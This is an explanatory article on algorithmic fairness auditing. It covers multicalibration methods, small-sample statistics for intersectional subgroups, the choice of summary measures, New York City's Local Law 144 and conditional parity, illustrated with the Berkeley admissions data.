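MCGrad trains a set of small decision trees to correct an existing model, and gives them the model's current score as an extra feature. A tree can then find a region such as "women over 60 with scores between 0.3 and 0.4" and adjust the predictions there. The next round starts from the corrected scores. Training stops when another round would no longer improve predictions on held-out data.

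In live tests, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling fits a single S-shaped correction to everyone's scores, regardless of group. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared models with and without MCGrad. It improved log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, for 88.7% of 120 models and, in a later period, for 80.3% of 65 models. Some models got worse, and in the worst tenth of the first batch overall calibration error rose by at least 7.6%. The researchers traced most of the failures they sampled to engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing on different populations.

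These results show that multicalibration need not hurt a business, which matters because Meta's engineers would not accept worse predictions in exchange. They are weak evidence about fairness, because none of the production measures compares groups. The trees are trained to minimize log loss, so part of the gain may come simply from adding more of them to a model that had room to improve.

On 11 public datasets, Tax and colleagues measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large number of automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. On a short list of groups they specified in advance, such as those based on race and age, MCGrad reduced it by 54% and the original algorithm by 36%. Only the original algorithm had been given those groups.

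### When ordinary training is enough

An earlier and larger comparison was much less favorable. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 groups, including some intersectional groups such as Black women, and measured calibration error in the worst-calibrated group. They also tried isotonic regression, an older method that fits one non-decreasing correction to all scores, regardless of group.

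| Model and task | Ordinary training | Better of two multicalibration algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Language model, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Larger neural network, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

The improvement in the first row is within the margin of error. On tabular data, models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated in each group too. Multicalibration helped poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often helped nearly as much. The gains were clearer for images and text, where the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. On toxic comments, however, isotonic regression did even better.

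The mortgage application data were an exception among the tabular datasets. Multicalibration lowered the worst group's calibration error by 0.03 to 0.07 for several common models, but reducing that error in a neural network lowered its accuracy by about 2%. This is consistent with the theorem about squared error, because the theorem compares the same model before and after correction, while Hansen and colleagues had to hold back some of the training data for the corrections. The worst group's calibration was best with 40% of the data held back, and accuracy was best with 10%.

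The medical data also show that a model can be reasonably well calibrated in each group while hardly distinguishing between its members, like the lender that gives every Black woman a score of 0.52. The original algorithm's best setting gave the same accuracy, 83.5%, whichever of six models it started from. Only about 17% of the cases are positive, so a model that answered "no" for everyone would be right about 83% of the time.

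Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can make predictions worse. Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Meta's measure is based on statistical evidence, so the same error counts for more in a larger group, and most of Meta's datasets were far larger. The teams' results were similar where their data were similar. MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8% on the medical data, which had about 11,000 records, but by 93% on an employment dataset with 3.2 million records. A lender with a few thousand applicants should therefore expect results closer to those of Hansen and colleagues.

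In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) ask whether multicalibration is worth the training data it uses. They analyze methods like MCGrad, for which earlier theory guaranteed calibration only on average over the groups, so one group's scores could still be very inaccurate. They prove a guarantee for every group, provided the trees are flexible enough to adjust one group's scores within one range without changing the rest. But more flexible trees need more data, so these methods do not necessarily need less data than the standard ones.

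### Biased outcome records

Multicalibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, so it cannot correct a bias in the records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider unfair data the most important fairness problem that their method does not address. A lender may have lent to too few people in a group to learn which of them repay, or may not collect the information that would identify the group's good borrowers. Even complete and accurate records can reflect low wages caused by past discrimination.

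Multicalibration is especially risky when the records are wrong for one group, because it reproduces the error. Suppose an employer has hired 200 Black women and 200 Black men, and 70% of each group do good work. Managers rate the men accurately but give good ratings to only 50% of the women. The employer's model starts with the correct score of 0.7 for everyone. Calibrating by race alone would lower all 400 scores to 0.6, the share of Black employees with good ratings. Multicalibration that treats Black women and Black men as separate groups keeps the men's scores at 0.7 and lowers the women's to 0.5.

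The finer requirement therefore doubles the penalty for Black women. The women's total squared error falls by 8 when measured against the managers' ratings, but rises by 8 when measured against the work they actually do. An auditor who has only the ratings would see an improvement and cannot detect the problem, because the new scores match those ratings in both groups.

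## Small samples and the choice of groups

To check either parity or calibration in every subgroup, an auditor needs enough records on each group to distinguish real gaps from chance, and someone has to decide which groups to check.

### How chance can look like unfairness

Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 cells, so even 100,000 applicants leave only about 98 per cell on average. If a lender approves half the applicants in a cell that size, the auditor knows the underlying approval rate only to within about 10 percentage points.

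Suppose the lender is fair and every applicant has a 50% chance of approval. An auditor who tests each cell separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, will wrongly flag about 51 cells as unfair. The lowest approval rate in any cell will typically be about 34% and the highest about 66%. The ratio between them is roughly 0.5, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Stricter tests reduce false alarms but miss more real gaps. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. With 1,024 cells, an observed gap must reach about 20 points to be flagged. If the lender approves 40% of one cell and 50% of everyone else, the corrected audit has about a 2% chance of detecting this 10-point gap. An auditor who tested only that cell would have about a 50% chance.

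Real audits may need even more groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 combinations for a European audit that covers gender, nine ethnic backgrounds, twelve nationalities and three yes/no attributes. Even without age, which their count leaves out, a sample of 100,000 people would average only about 39 per combination.

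### Weighting, pooling and extra data

Subgroup fairness limits the effect of noise by giving small groups less weight. This gives those groups less protection, and Himmelreich and colleagues point out that it also discourages organizations from collecting data on them. Suppose a model is right about 80% of people overall but only 60% of a group that makes up 1% of the records. The group's weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. If the organization collects more records until the group makes up 10% of the data, the weighted gap rises to about 0.018, even if the model stays the same.

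The researchers observed this effect when they trained models on growing numbers of records from small groups. Measured unfairness rose for every small group in two of the four datasets they describe, and for most small groups in the other two. An auditor could remove the incentive by weighting each group by its share of the population instead of its share of the sample, but small groups would still get a weaker guarantee.

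An auditor can also borrow information from related cells. The estimate for each cell starts from the additive guess, which assumes that each attribute has a separate effect, and is adjusted toward the cell's observed rate, with a larger adjustment for larger cells. Suppose the guess for disabled Black women is 40%, but the lender approved only 20% of them. If cells' true approval rates usually differ from the guesses by about 5 percentage points, the combined estimate is about 36% for a cell of 25 women and 21% for a cell of 2,500.

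Pooling works well if most cells follow the pattern of the marginal groups. But fairness gerrymandering departs from that pattern, so pooling can hide the gap that an intersectional audit is meant to find. Foulds and colleagues have used Bayesian models to estimate fairness in small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that such models may be more accurate than raw rates, but prefer confidence intervals, which they consider better suited to ethical evaluation.

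Sometimes an auditor has data on enough people but too few recorded outcomes. A lender, for example, may know every applicant's race, sex and score but only some applicants' repayment history. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that uses a calibrated model to fill in the missing outcomes. The method can make estimates of true positive rates more precise, but it cannot add people to a small cell.

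### Testing every group at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate margins of error that hold for all groups together. Their method uses the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit records, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
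2. Measure how far each group's gap in the new sample is from its gap in the original records. Adjust for group size and note the largest difference.
3. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that the largest difference exceeds only 5% of the time.
4. Use that value to set a margin of error for every group.

With enough data, there is a 95% chance that all the resulting bounds are correct. The margins can also be narrower than Bonferroni's because the method accounts for overlap between groups. For example, errors for women and for Black women tend to rise and fall together because the two groups share members.

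The guarantee requires a random sample of people who were not in the model's training data, and a class of groups with a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is also only approximate in small samples. In simulations, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held 82% to 84% with 100 records and 88% to 91% with 1,600.

The bounds for very small groups are valid but too wide to be useful. Cherian and Candès set a minimum group size, which is 1% of the sample in their experiments. Halving a group widens its margin by about 41% above this size, but quadruples it below.

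The researchers use a looser standard for raising alarms, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate of fairness. They limit the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are wrong. At a limit of 10%, an auditor who flags 30 cells should expect no more than about three false alarms.

They applied this method to 6,781 defendants with COMPAS scores, looking for groups with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. A false positive here is a defendant labeled high-risk who did not reoffend within two years. The best-known earlier analysis had compared Black and white defendants. The new audit flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every other group under 25. This suggests that the problem affects young people more generally, which auditors who checked only race and sex would have missed.

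The audit flagged different groups when it compared how often high-risk labels were correct. These labels were less often correct for women, women under 25 and white women under 25, so it flagged those groups. Among defendants labeled high-risk, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to reoffend, by at least 1.87 points at 90% confidence.

### Penalizing only gaps that exceed noise

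A training method designed to close gaps between groups can also respond to gaps that are only noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that exceeds its margin of error, called the significant excess. Suppose a lender approves 30% of a group and 50% of everyone else, a gap of 20 points. If the group has 20 members, the margin is just over 20 points, so the excess is zero. If it has 80, the margin is about 10 points, which leaves an excess of about 10.

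The paper's training method, SAFER, penalizes a group's gap mainly when the evidence for it passes the usual 5% threshold. The researchers compared it with an ordinary penalty on every gap, using true positive rates. This table shows the prediction error, measured by log loss, of the most accurate version of each method that cut the average significant excess by at least half:

| Dataset | SAFER | Penalty on every gap |
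|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ACS Coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did better on all five datasets, but the difference was large only on Adult. The comparison favors SAFER because it uses the measure that SAFER was designed to reduce. Ignoring noise explains at most part of the advantage. On COMPAS, removing the evidence threshold made no difference. On Adult, much of the benefit came from measuring gaps in the model's decisions instead of its predicted probabilities.

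German Credit provides the clearest evidence for the threshold. The training data had only 500 people in 32 groups, averaging about 11 good borrowers per group, and almost no gap was large enough to rule out chance. With the threshold, log loss stayed near 0.53 even under a strong fairness penalty. Without the threshold, the penalty also applied to gaps that might have been noise, and log loss rose to 0.69, no better than giving everyone a 50% chance of repaying.

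The same caution can leave real unfairness in place. If the lender's 20-point gap for the group of 20 is real, SAFER does almost nothing to correct it. The threshold also isn't adjusted for the number of groups. The Taiwan Credit experiment had about 285 groups, so roughly 14 could pass a 5% threshold by chance.

### Who has the burden of proof

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness. The measure should hold every group to the same standard, apply one idea of fairness consistently, and not reward organizations for avoiding data or making predictions they know to be wrong. Size weighting fails the first requirement. The researchers think Molina and Loiseau's approximate criterion fails the second, because it allows severe discrimination against a small enough number of people.

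Their own proposal replaces equality with a minimum standard, so that a model is fair if it performs well enough for every group. In the optimist version, the model counts as good enough until the data show otherwise, and its score is the lowest upper end of any group's confidence interval. In the pessimist version, the model counts as not good enough until the data show that it is, and its score is the lowest lower end.

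Suppose a model is right about 80% of the 1,000 people in group A, which gives a 90% confidence interval of 78% to 82%. It is right about 72% of group B. The scores then depend on the size of group B:

| Size of group B | Interval for group B | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57% to 87% | 82% | 57% |
| 400 | 68% to 76% | 76% | 68% |

With only 25 people in group B, the optimist cannot rule out that the model is 82% accurate for every group. More data would lower the optimist's score, so a company that wanted to look fair would have a reason not to collect any. The pessimist's score rises with more data, which gives the company a reason to collect more.

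Himmelreich and colleagues concede this weakness of the optimist's version but found little sign of it in practice. On 18 datasets, both scores tended to rise as the models trained on more records from the group that determined the score. But the researchers measured accuracy on all of a group's records, including those used in training, so part of the increase could come from memorization.

The pessimist's version is weak in a different way, because a very small group can determine the score. On German Credit, the score of 12% came from a group of two, the only divorced or separated men aged 25 or under. The formula also gives a margin of error of zero if a model is right about everyone in a group, even a group of one. Himmelreich and colleagues present both scores as illustrations and leave the problems of overlapping groups and multiple testing largely unsolved.

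A minimum standard also allows large gaps between groups above the minimum. If the minimum is 70% accuracy, a model can pass with 71% for Black women and 99% for white men. People who think fairness requires equality would reject that result.

### Where to stop dividing groups

None of these methods determines which attributes to include. Kong (2022) argues in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that anyone who defines fairness as parity between combinations of attributes must either keep splitting groups or stop at an arbitrary point.

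Kong imagines a company whose hiring model, trained on 25 years of records, favors white men over Asian women. The company could require equal hiring rates for every combination of race and sex. But suppose the model also favors Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities over Asian men who are US citizens and attended West Coast universities. The company must then decide whether to protect visa status and university too. Thirty yes/no attributes would produce more than a billion combinations, many of them empty. If the company keeps splitting groups until each contains one person, parity means giving every applicant the same chance of being hired. She doubts that such a requirement would address racism or sexism at all.

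Stopping earlier avoids that result, but Kong thinks it allows gerrymandering again. Kearns and colleagues criticized audits that check only a few groups chosen in advance, yet their method largely ignores groups with too little data. A group may be rare in the data because of discrimination. In Kong's example, the company rarely promoted Asian women and many of them left, so it has few records of successful Asian women.

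One way to choose groups is to use the attributes that discrimination law protects. Kong objects that the law can be slow to recognize discrimination, and that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively new. An organization may also fail to record a category. Airport staff who operate body scanners have to select "male" or "female" for each traveler, so the scanner's records cannot show whether nonbinary travelers trigger more false alarms.

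The dilemma is a strong objection to choosing groups by sample size alone, but a list of groups can be incomplete without being arbitrary. In Kong's example, the company has a history of holding back Asian women, while the lower success of West Coast graduates might be a coincidence. Her own view also gives a reason to stop adding groups, because it prioritizes people disadvantaged by racism, sexism and other forms of oppression.

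Defenders of statistical criteria can also separate the question of who deserves protection from the question of whose treatment an auditor can measure. If the data include too few disabled Black women, the auditor can report that the model's treatment of them is unknown. This is more honest than declaring the model fair or leaving the group out of the report.

### Attributes and social structures

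Kong's second objection is that combinations of attributes don't capture the subject of intersectionality theory, which is how systems such as racism and sexism work together. Face analysis software makes the most errors on women with darker skin, partly because its training photos include few of them. Kong traces this shortage to the assumptions of the people who collect the photos, their low pay and lack of power, and the small number of Black women in engineering jobs. Equalizing the error rates would not change these conditions.

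Kong also argues that equal rates are not always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, and the program admits a third of each group, or 10 white men and 1 Black woman. This preserves the existing imbalance. Black people earn only 1.1% of American philosophy PhDs, compared with 8.8% of all doctorates. Kong thinks the program may need to admit two or all three of the Black women. Comparing admission rates cannot settle whether it should, because that depends on the case for preferential treatment.

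A defender of statistical criteria can accept much of this. Measuring a gap in error rates does not identify its cause, and Himmelreich and colleagues agree that intersectional fairness probably requires more than measuring models. But measurement can still lead to improvements. It did so when the three companies in *Gender Shades* reduced their errors on darker women without first fixing the social causes, though those causes could produce similar errors in other products.

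### How the choice of summary changes the ranking

Auditors who agree on the groups still have to compare models, and many reduce all the group rates to one number. Here are the approval rates of two invented lending models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 70% | 90% |
| White women | 70% | 90% |
| Black men | 45% | 90% |
| Black women | 45% | 60% |
| Largest gap | 25 points | 30 points |
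| Average gap between two cells | 16.7 points | 15 points |
| Lowest rate divided by highest | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Model A is fairer when measured by the largest gap, but model B is fairer when measured by the average gap or the ratio of approvals. With refusals, the ratio is 30/55, or 0.55, for model A and 10/40, or 0.25, for model B, so model A looks fairer. Model A disadvantages all Black applicants, while model B disadvantages only Black women and approves more people in every cell. Choosing a summary is partly a moral judgment about which pattern is worse.

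Monnier and colleagues found similar reversals in real models. They trained seven models on the Adult dataset and compared true positive rates across ten groups defined by race and sex. Each model ranked as the fairest by at least one summary measure. One was the fairest when judged by its largest gap but the least fair when judged by the share of its gaps above a threshold. The researchers did not report margins of error for these rankings, so some of the disagreement could be noise.

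Adding groups makes such disagreements more common. Monnier and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of group rates and measured how closely pairs of summary measures agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight.

They recommend choosing a measure to fit the harm. If the main concern is that one group faces a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, an auditor could count very large gaps. If the concern is widespread income inequality, adding up all the gaps makes more sense.

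### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to publish a rate for each group instead of a single summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits consider only sex and race or ethnicity.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed requirements. The rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. An independent auditor must examine a tool within the year before an employer uses it. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the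 highest one to get the impact ratio. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's first example, which covers 2,571 applicants, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. The tool selected 7 of the 17, or 41%, for a ratio of 0.79. Because these women are 0.7% of the applicants, the auditor could omit their ratio. The auditor would still have to explain the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

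Leaving out a group of 17 is statistically reasonable, because selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But a percentage is a poor measure of how much data a group has. In an audit of 100,000 people, the rule would let the auditor leave out a group of 1,900, even though its selection rate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points. The rule's second example has only 168 applicants, so the auditor must include a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum percentage.

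The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing very unequal results, although other discrimination laws still apply. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight may therefore not need an audit. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, which could hide gaps that run in opposite directions at different companies.

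The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 was "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

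WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That forecast is about the department's work in general, not Local Law 144 in particular.

### Missing demographic data

An employer cannot calculate these ratios without knowing applicants' race and sex. The first example in New York's rule leaves out another 250 people, 9% of everyone the tool assessed, because their race, sex or both are unknown. Among the applicants whose race and sex are known, the tool selected 75 of 164 Black women, or 46%. Suppose 50 of the 250 were also Black women. The selection rate for Black women would fall to 35% if the tool had rejected all 50 and rise to 58% if it had selected them all. The employer must publish the number of unknown applicants, but the ratios do not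 reflect this uncertainty.

Incorrect records of group membership can also hide part of a gap. Suppose a lender approves 30% of Black women and 50% of everyone else, but a fifth of the people recorded as Black women belong to other groups. Their recorded approval rate is then 34%, so the gap appears to be 16 percentage points instead of 20. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* lists uncertain group membership as an unsolved problem for SAFER.

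Checking more attributes requires more sensitive information about each person. An audit of ten attributes might have to link each applicant's race, religion, disability and sexual orientation in one record. Publishing results for small groups can also expose individuals. If the results show that a hiring tool rejected all four applicants from a group, anyone who knows that a particular person was in the group and applied can tell that the tool rejected that person. Himmelreich and colleagues accept privacy as a reason to collect less data, but they don't accept the wish to protect a good fairness score as a reason.

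## Comparing people who are alike in relevant respects

Demographic parity compares everyone in one group with everyone in another, even if the groups differ in ways that matter for the decision. Conditional parity compares only people who match on legitimate factors, such as the program they applied to or their credit history. Equalized odds also compares matched people, but matches them on the actual outcome.

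Matching matters because a gap between groups can appear even when comparable people are treated the same. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, imagine a university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine accepts 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, regardless of sex. But 800 of the women apply to medicine and 800 of the men to computer science, so the university accepts 24% of women and 36% of men.

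Two groups can also have equal overall acceptance rates when comparable people are treated differently. Suppose medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, while computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. Of 1,000 women, 750 apply to computer science and the rest to medicine. Of 1,000 men, 750 apply to medicine and the rest to computer science. The university then accepts 30% of each sex, even though women's acceptance rate is ten percentage points lower than men's in both programs.

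### The Berkeley admissions data

The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues published an analysis that looked for the departments responsible. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Bickel's team found no significant differences within departments. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

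Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
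| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Departments A and B admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. About 51% of the men applied to one of them, but only 7% of the women did.

Freedman and colleagues also calculated what the overall admission rates would have been if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions. The rate would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, which reverses the gap. Almost all of the women's advantage comes from department A. Without that department, both averages are about 33%.

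### Three ways to measure a conditional gap

The biased university, with 800 of the women applying to medicine and 800 of the men to computer science, can serve as a shared example for three versions of conditional parity:

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 | 50 | 70 | 360 |
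| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men.

Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates at every value l of the legitimate factors L:

P(D = 1 | L = l, B = woman) = P(D = 1 | L = l, B = man)

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies this definition to decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. The university fails the test by ten points in each program. It doesn't show how much of the overall 22-point gap comes from the choice of program.

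Žliobaitė and colleagues calculate that part, which they call explainable discrimination. First they estimate the rate each program would have had without bias, by taking the simple average of its rates for men and women:

P*(l) = ½ × [P(D = 1 | L = l, B = man) + P(D = 1 | L = l, B = woman)]

This gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained gap is then a sum over the programs:

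Σ [P(L = l | B = man) − P(L = l | B = woman)] × P*(l)

For the university, this is (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.12. Program choice therefore explains 12 of the 22 points, and the researchers call the other 10 bad discrimination.

Using the simple average assumes that men and women within each program are equally capable. Using each program's actual acceptance rate instead would hide part of the bias. Medicine accepts 17% of its applicants and computer science 43%, but medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women and the program treats women worse. With these rates, the explained gap would rise to 15.6 points.

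For the six Berkeley departments, the formula attributes about 18 points to department choice. The actual gap was 14 points, so the remainder is about four points in women's favor.

That remainder is a weighted average of the gaps within departments, so opposite biases can cancel. If medicine were biased against women and computer science against men, the formula could yield a value of zero for bad discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues point out the same weakness in a related causal measure. The first definition avoids this problem by requiring parity in each program separately.

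Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, developed the third version, conditional demographic disparity, for European discrimination cases. It compares women's share of the rejected applicants with their share of the accepted ones. A disparity exists at l if

P(B = woman | D = 0, L = l) > P(B = woman | D = 1, L = l)

In medicine, women are 82% of rejected applicants and 71% of accepted ones. In computer science, the shares are 23% and 16%. A disparity exists exactly when women's acceptance rate is lower than men's, so this version always agrees with the first about whether a program disadvantages women. It differs in purpose, because Wachter and colleagues want companies to report the size of the disparity as evidence and judges to decide whether it is unlawful.

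They prefer it to a test they find implicit in some European judgments, which requires the protected group to be a majority of the disadvantaged people and a minority of the advantaged ones. The Berkeley figures would fail that test even before conditioning, because women were 46% of the applicants whom the six departments rejected. A company could also exploit the test by splitting women into Black women, white women and Asian women until no group was a majority. Comparing each group's share of the disadvantaged people with its share of the advantaged ones prevents this.

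In the Berkeley data, women make up about 41% of admitted applicants and 39% of rejected applicants when the departments are averaged, weighted by size. These figures correct a misprint in the paper's count for department B. Wachter and colleagues attribute the differences between individual departments to chance. That is plausible for five departments but not for department A, where chance would produce a gap as large as 20 points only about one time in 30,000.

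### Gerrymandering within credit-score bands

None of these versions prevents fairness gerrymandering if the auditor checks race and sex separately. Consider a lender that treats credit scores as legitimate and has equal numbers of Black men, white women, Black women and white men in each score band:

| Credit score | Black men | White women | Black women | White men | Each race and each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
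| High | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Low | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Within each band, approval rates are the same for both races and both sexes. The lender passes conditional statistical parity and shows no bad discrimination or conditional demographic disparity. Yet Black women with high scores are no more likely to get a loan than Black men with low scores. A harsher lender could approve only Black men and white women in every band and still pass.

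Matching on credit scores and dividing people into cells solve different problems, so an auditor needs to do both:

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a, B = b) must be the same for every race a and sex b

Wachter and colleagues say their measure can reveal intersectional discrimination. It can if the auditor compares Black women with everyone else, or conditions on race while comparing the sexes. Among Black applicants with high scores, women are 36% of those approved and 83% of those refused. But an auditor who conditions only on credit scores will find no disparity.

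### Too few comparable people

Conditioning makes small samples smaller. Department B had 25 female applicants, enough to estimate their admission rate only to within about 18 percentage points. Dividing them by race as well would leave some groups almost empty. Combining ten yes/no protected attributes with four score bands would produce 4,096 groups.

Auditors can use broader bands, but then the people in a band are less alike. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated the number of prior convictions as a legitimate factor and sorted defendants into four bins: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. A defendant with five convictions therefore counts as comparable to one with 20.

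Training a separate model for each program would also leave less data for each model. Žliobaitė and colleagues instead correct the past decisions in each program and train one model on all of them. One of their methods, local massaging, ranks the applicants in each program and changes the decisions closest to the cutoff. At the biased university, it would accept 50 women who had been rejected and reject 50 men who had been accepted. Medicine would then accept 20% of each sex, and computer science would accept 40%.

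A newer test called CONDOR, from Ferrara's 2026 thesis, avoids bins altogether. It is meant for rankings whose scoring formula is secret:

1. Predict each person's rank from the legitimate features, using a flexible statistical model.
2. Predict the protected attributes from the same features.
3. Subtract both predictions from the actual values.
4. Test whether what remains of the rank is related to what remains of the protected attributes.

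The test measures that relation with distance correlation, which is zero only if two sets of quantities are independent. Given enough data, an auditor who enters race and sex together could therefore detect a preference for Black men and white women that would be missed by entering them one at a time. The predictions are also unreliable where groups hardly overlap, for example if almost no Black women have high credit scores.

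Ferrara's thesis also describes a test for biases that cancel inside a model, such as one feature that helps women and another that hurts them. The test uses Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features. It trains a second model to predict people's protected attributes from those values, and counts better-than-chance accuracy as unequal treatment. This is much stricter than conditional parity. If incomes differ by race, income's contribution to the predictions usually will too, so the test could flag a lender that treats applicants with equal incomes alike.

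### Who decides what is legitimate

The result of a conditional test depends heavily on the choice of factors. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that if every variable counts as legitimate, conditional parity imposes no constraint. A company that chooses the factors itself can look for ones that explain its gap.

Some explanatory factors are easy to reject. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) accepts working hours as a possible explanation for differences in pay between men and women, but rejects the labels "husband" and "wife" because they restate a person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues found that treating such labels as legitimate would explain away much of the income gap in the Adult census data. They conclude that the law or experts in the field must decide which factors are legitimate.

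Wachter and colleagues argue that courts and regulators should make that choice, because developers lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They also warn against searching every combination of factors for a disparity, since some combinations will show one by chance.

Philosophers disagree about which inequalities are acceptable. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) explain in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that egalitarians usually want equality only in some respects. Some object only to inequalities that people did not choose, while others accept inequalities that people deserve. On the first view, applicants' choice of department could justify different admission rates only if they chose freely. On the second, a university might look at grades instead.

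A factor can also look legitimate even though discrimination produced it. Imagine 100 Black and 100 white defendants who have behaved in exactly the same way. Because the police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, 60 of the Black defendants have a criminal record but only 30 of the white defendants do. A judge detains half of those with a record and a tenth of those without one, regardless of race. The judge therefore detains 34 Black and 22 white defendants, even though conditional parity holds exactly. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in criminal records, which biased policing produced.

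In the Berkeley case, Bickel and colleagues cleared the admissions committees and attributed the overall gap to wider societal biases that affected where women applied. Conditioning on department also takes the number of places in each department as given, although a university has some control over that number. The analysis is therefore better evidence about the admissions committees than about the university as a whole. With a causal model, an analyst can state which routes from sex to admission count as unfair.

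### Hidden differences between applicants

Matching people on a legitimate factor can even make them less comparable. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the Berkeley analysis in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. He showed that the analysis can be wrong if an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

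For example, suppose an engineering department has 400 male applicants, half of them well prepared in mathematics. Women with weak preparation are discouraged from applying, so only 200 women apply, all of them well prepared. The department admits 80% of well-prepared applicants and 20% of the others, regardless of sex. It therefore admits 80% of the women but only 50% of the men, and appears to favor women by 30 percentage points.

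Now suppose the department discriminates and admits only 50% of the well-prepared women. Its admission rates for men and women are then both 50%, so it passes conditional parity, although well-prepared women are 30 percentage points less likely to get in than well-prepared men.

The distortion arises because sex and preparation both affect who applies to the department. They may be unrelated among all potential applicants, but among those who apply to engineering, the women are better prepared. This could explain department A's high admission rate for women, or could hide discrimination in departments where the rates look equal. The published table does not include qualifications, so it cannot show whether either is true.

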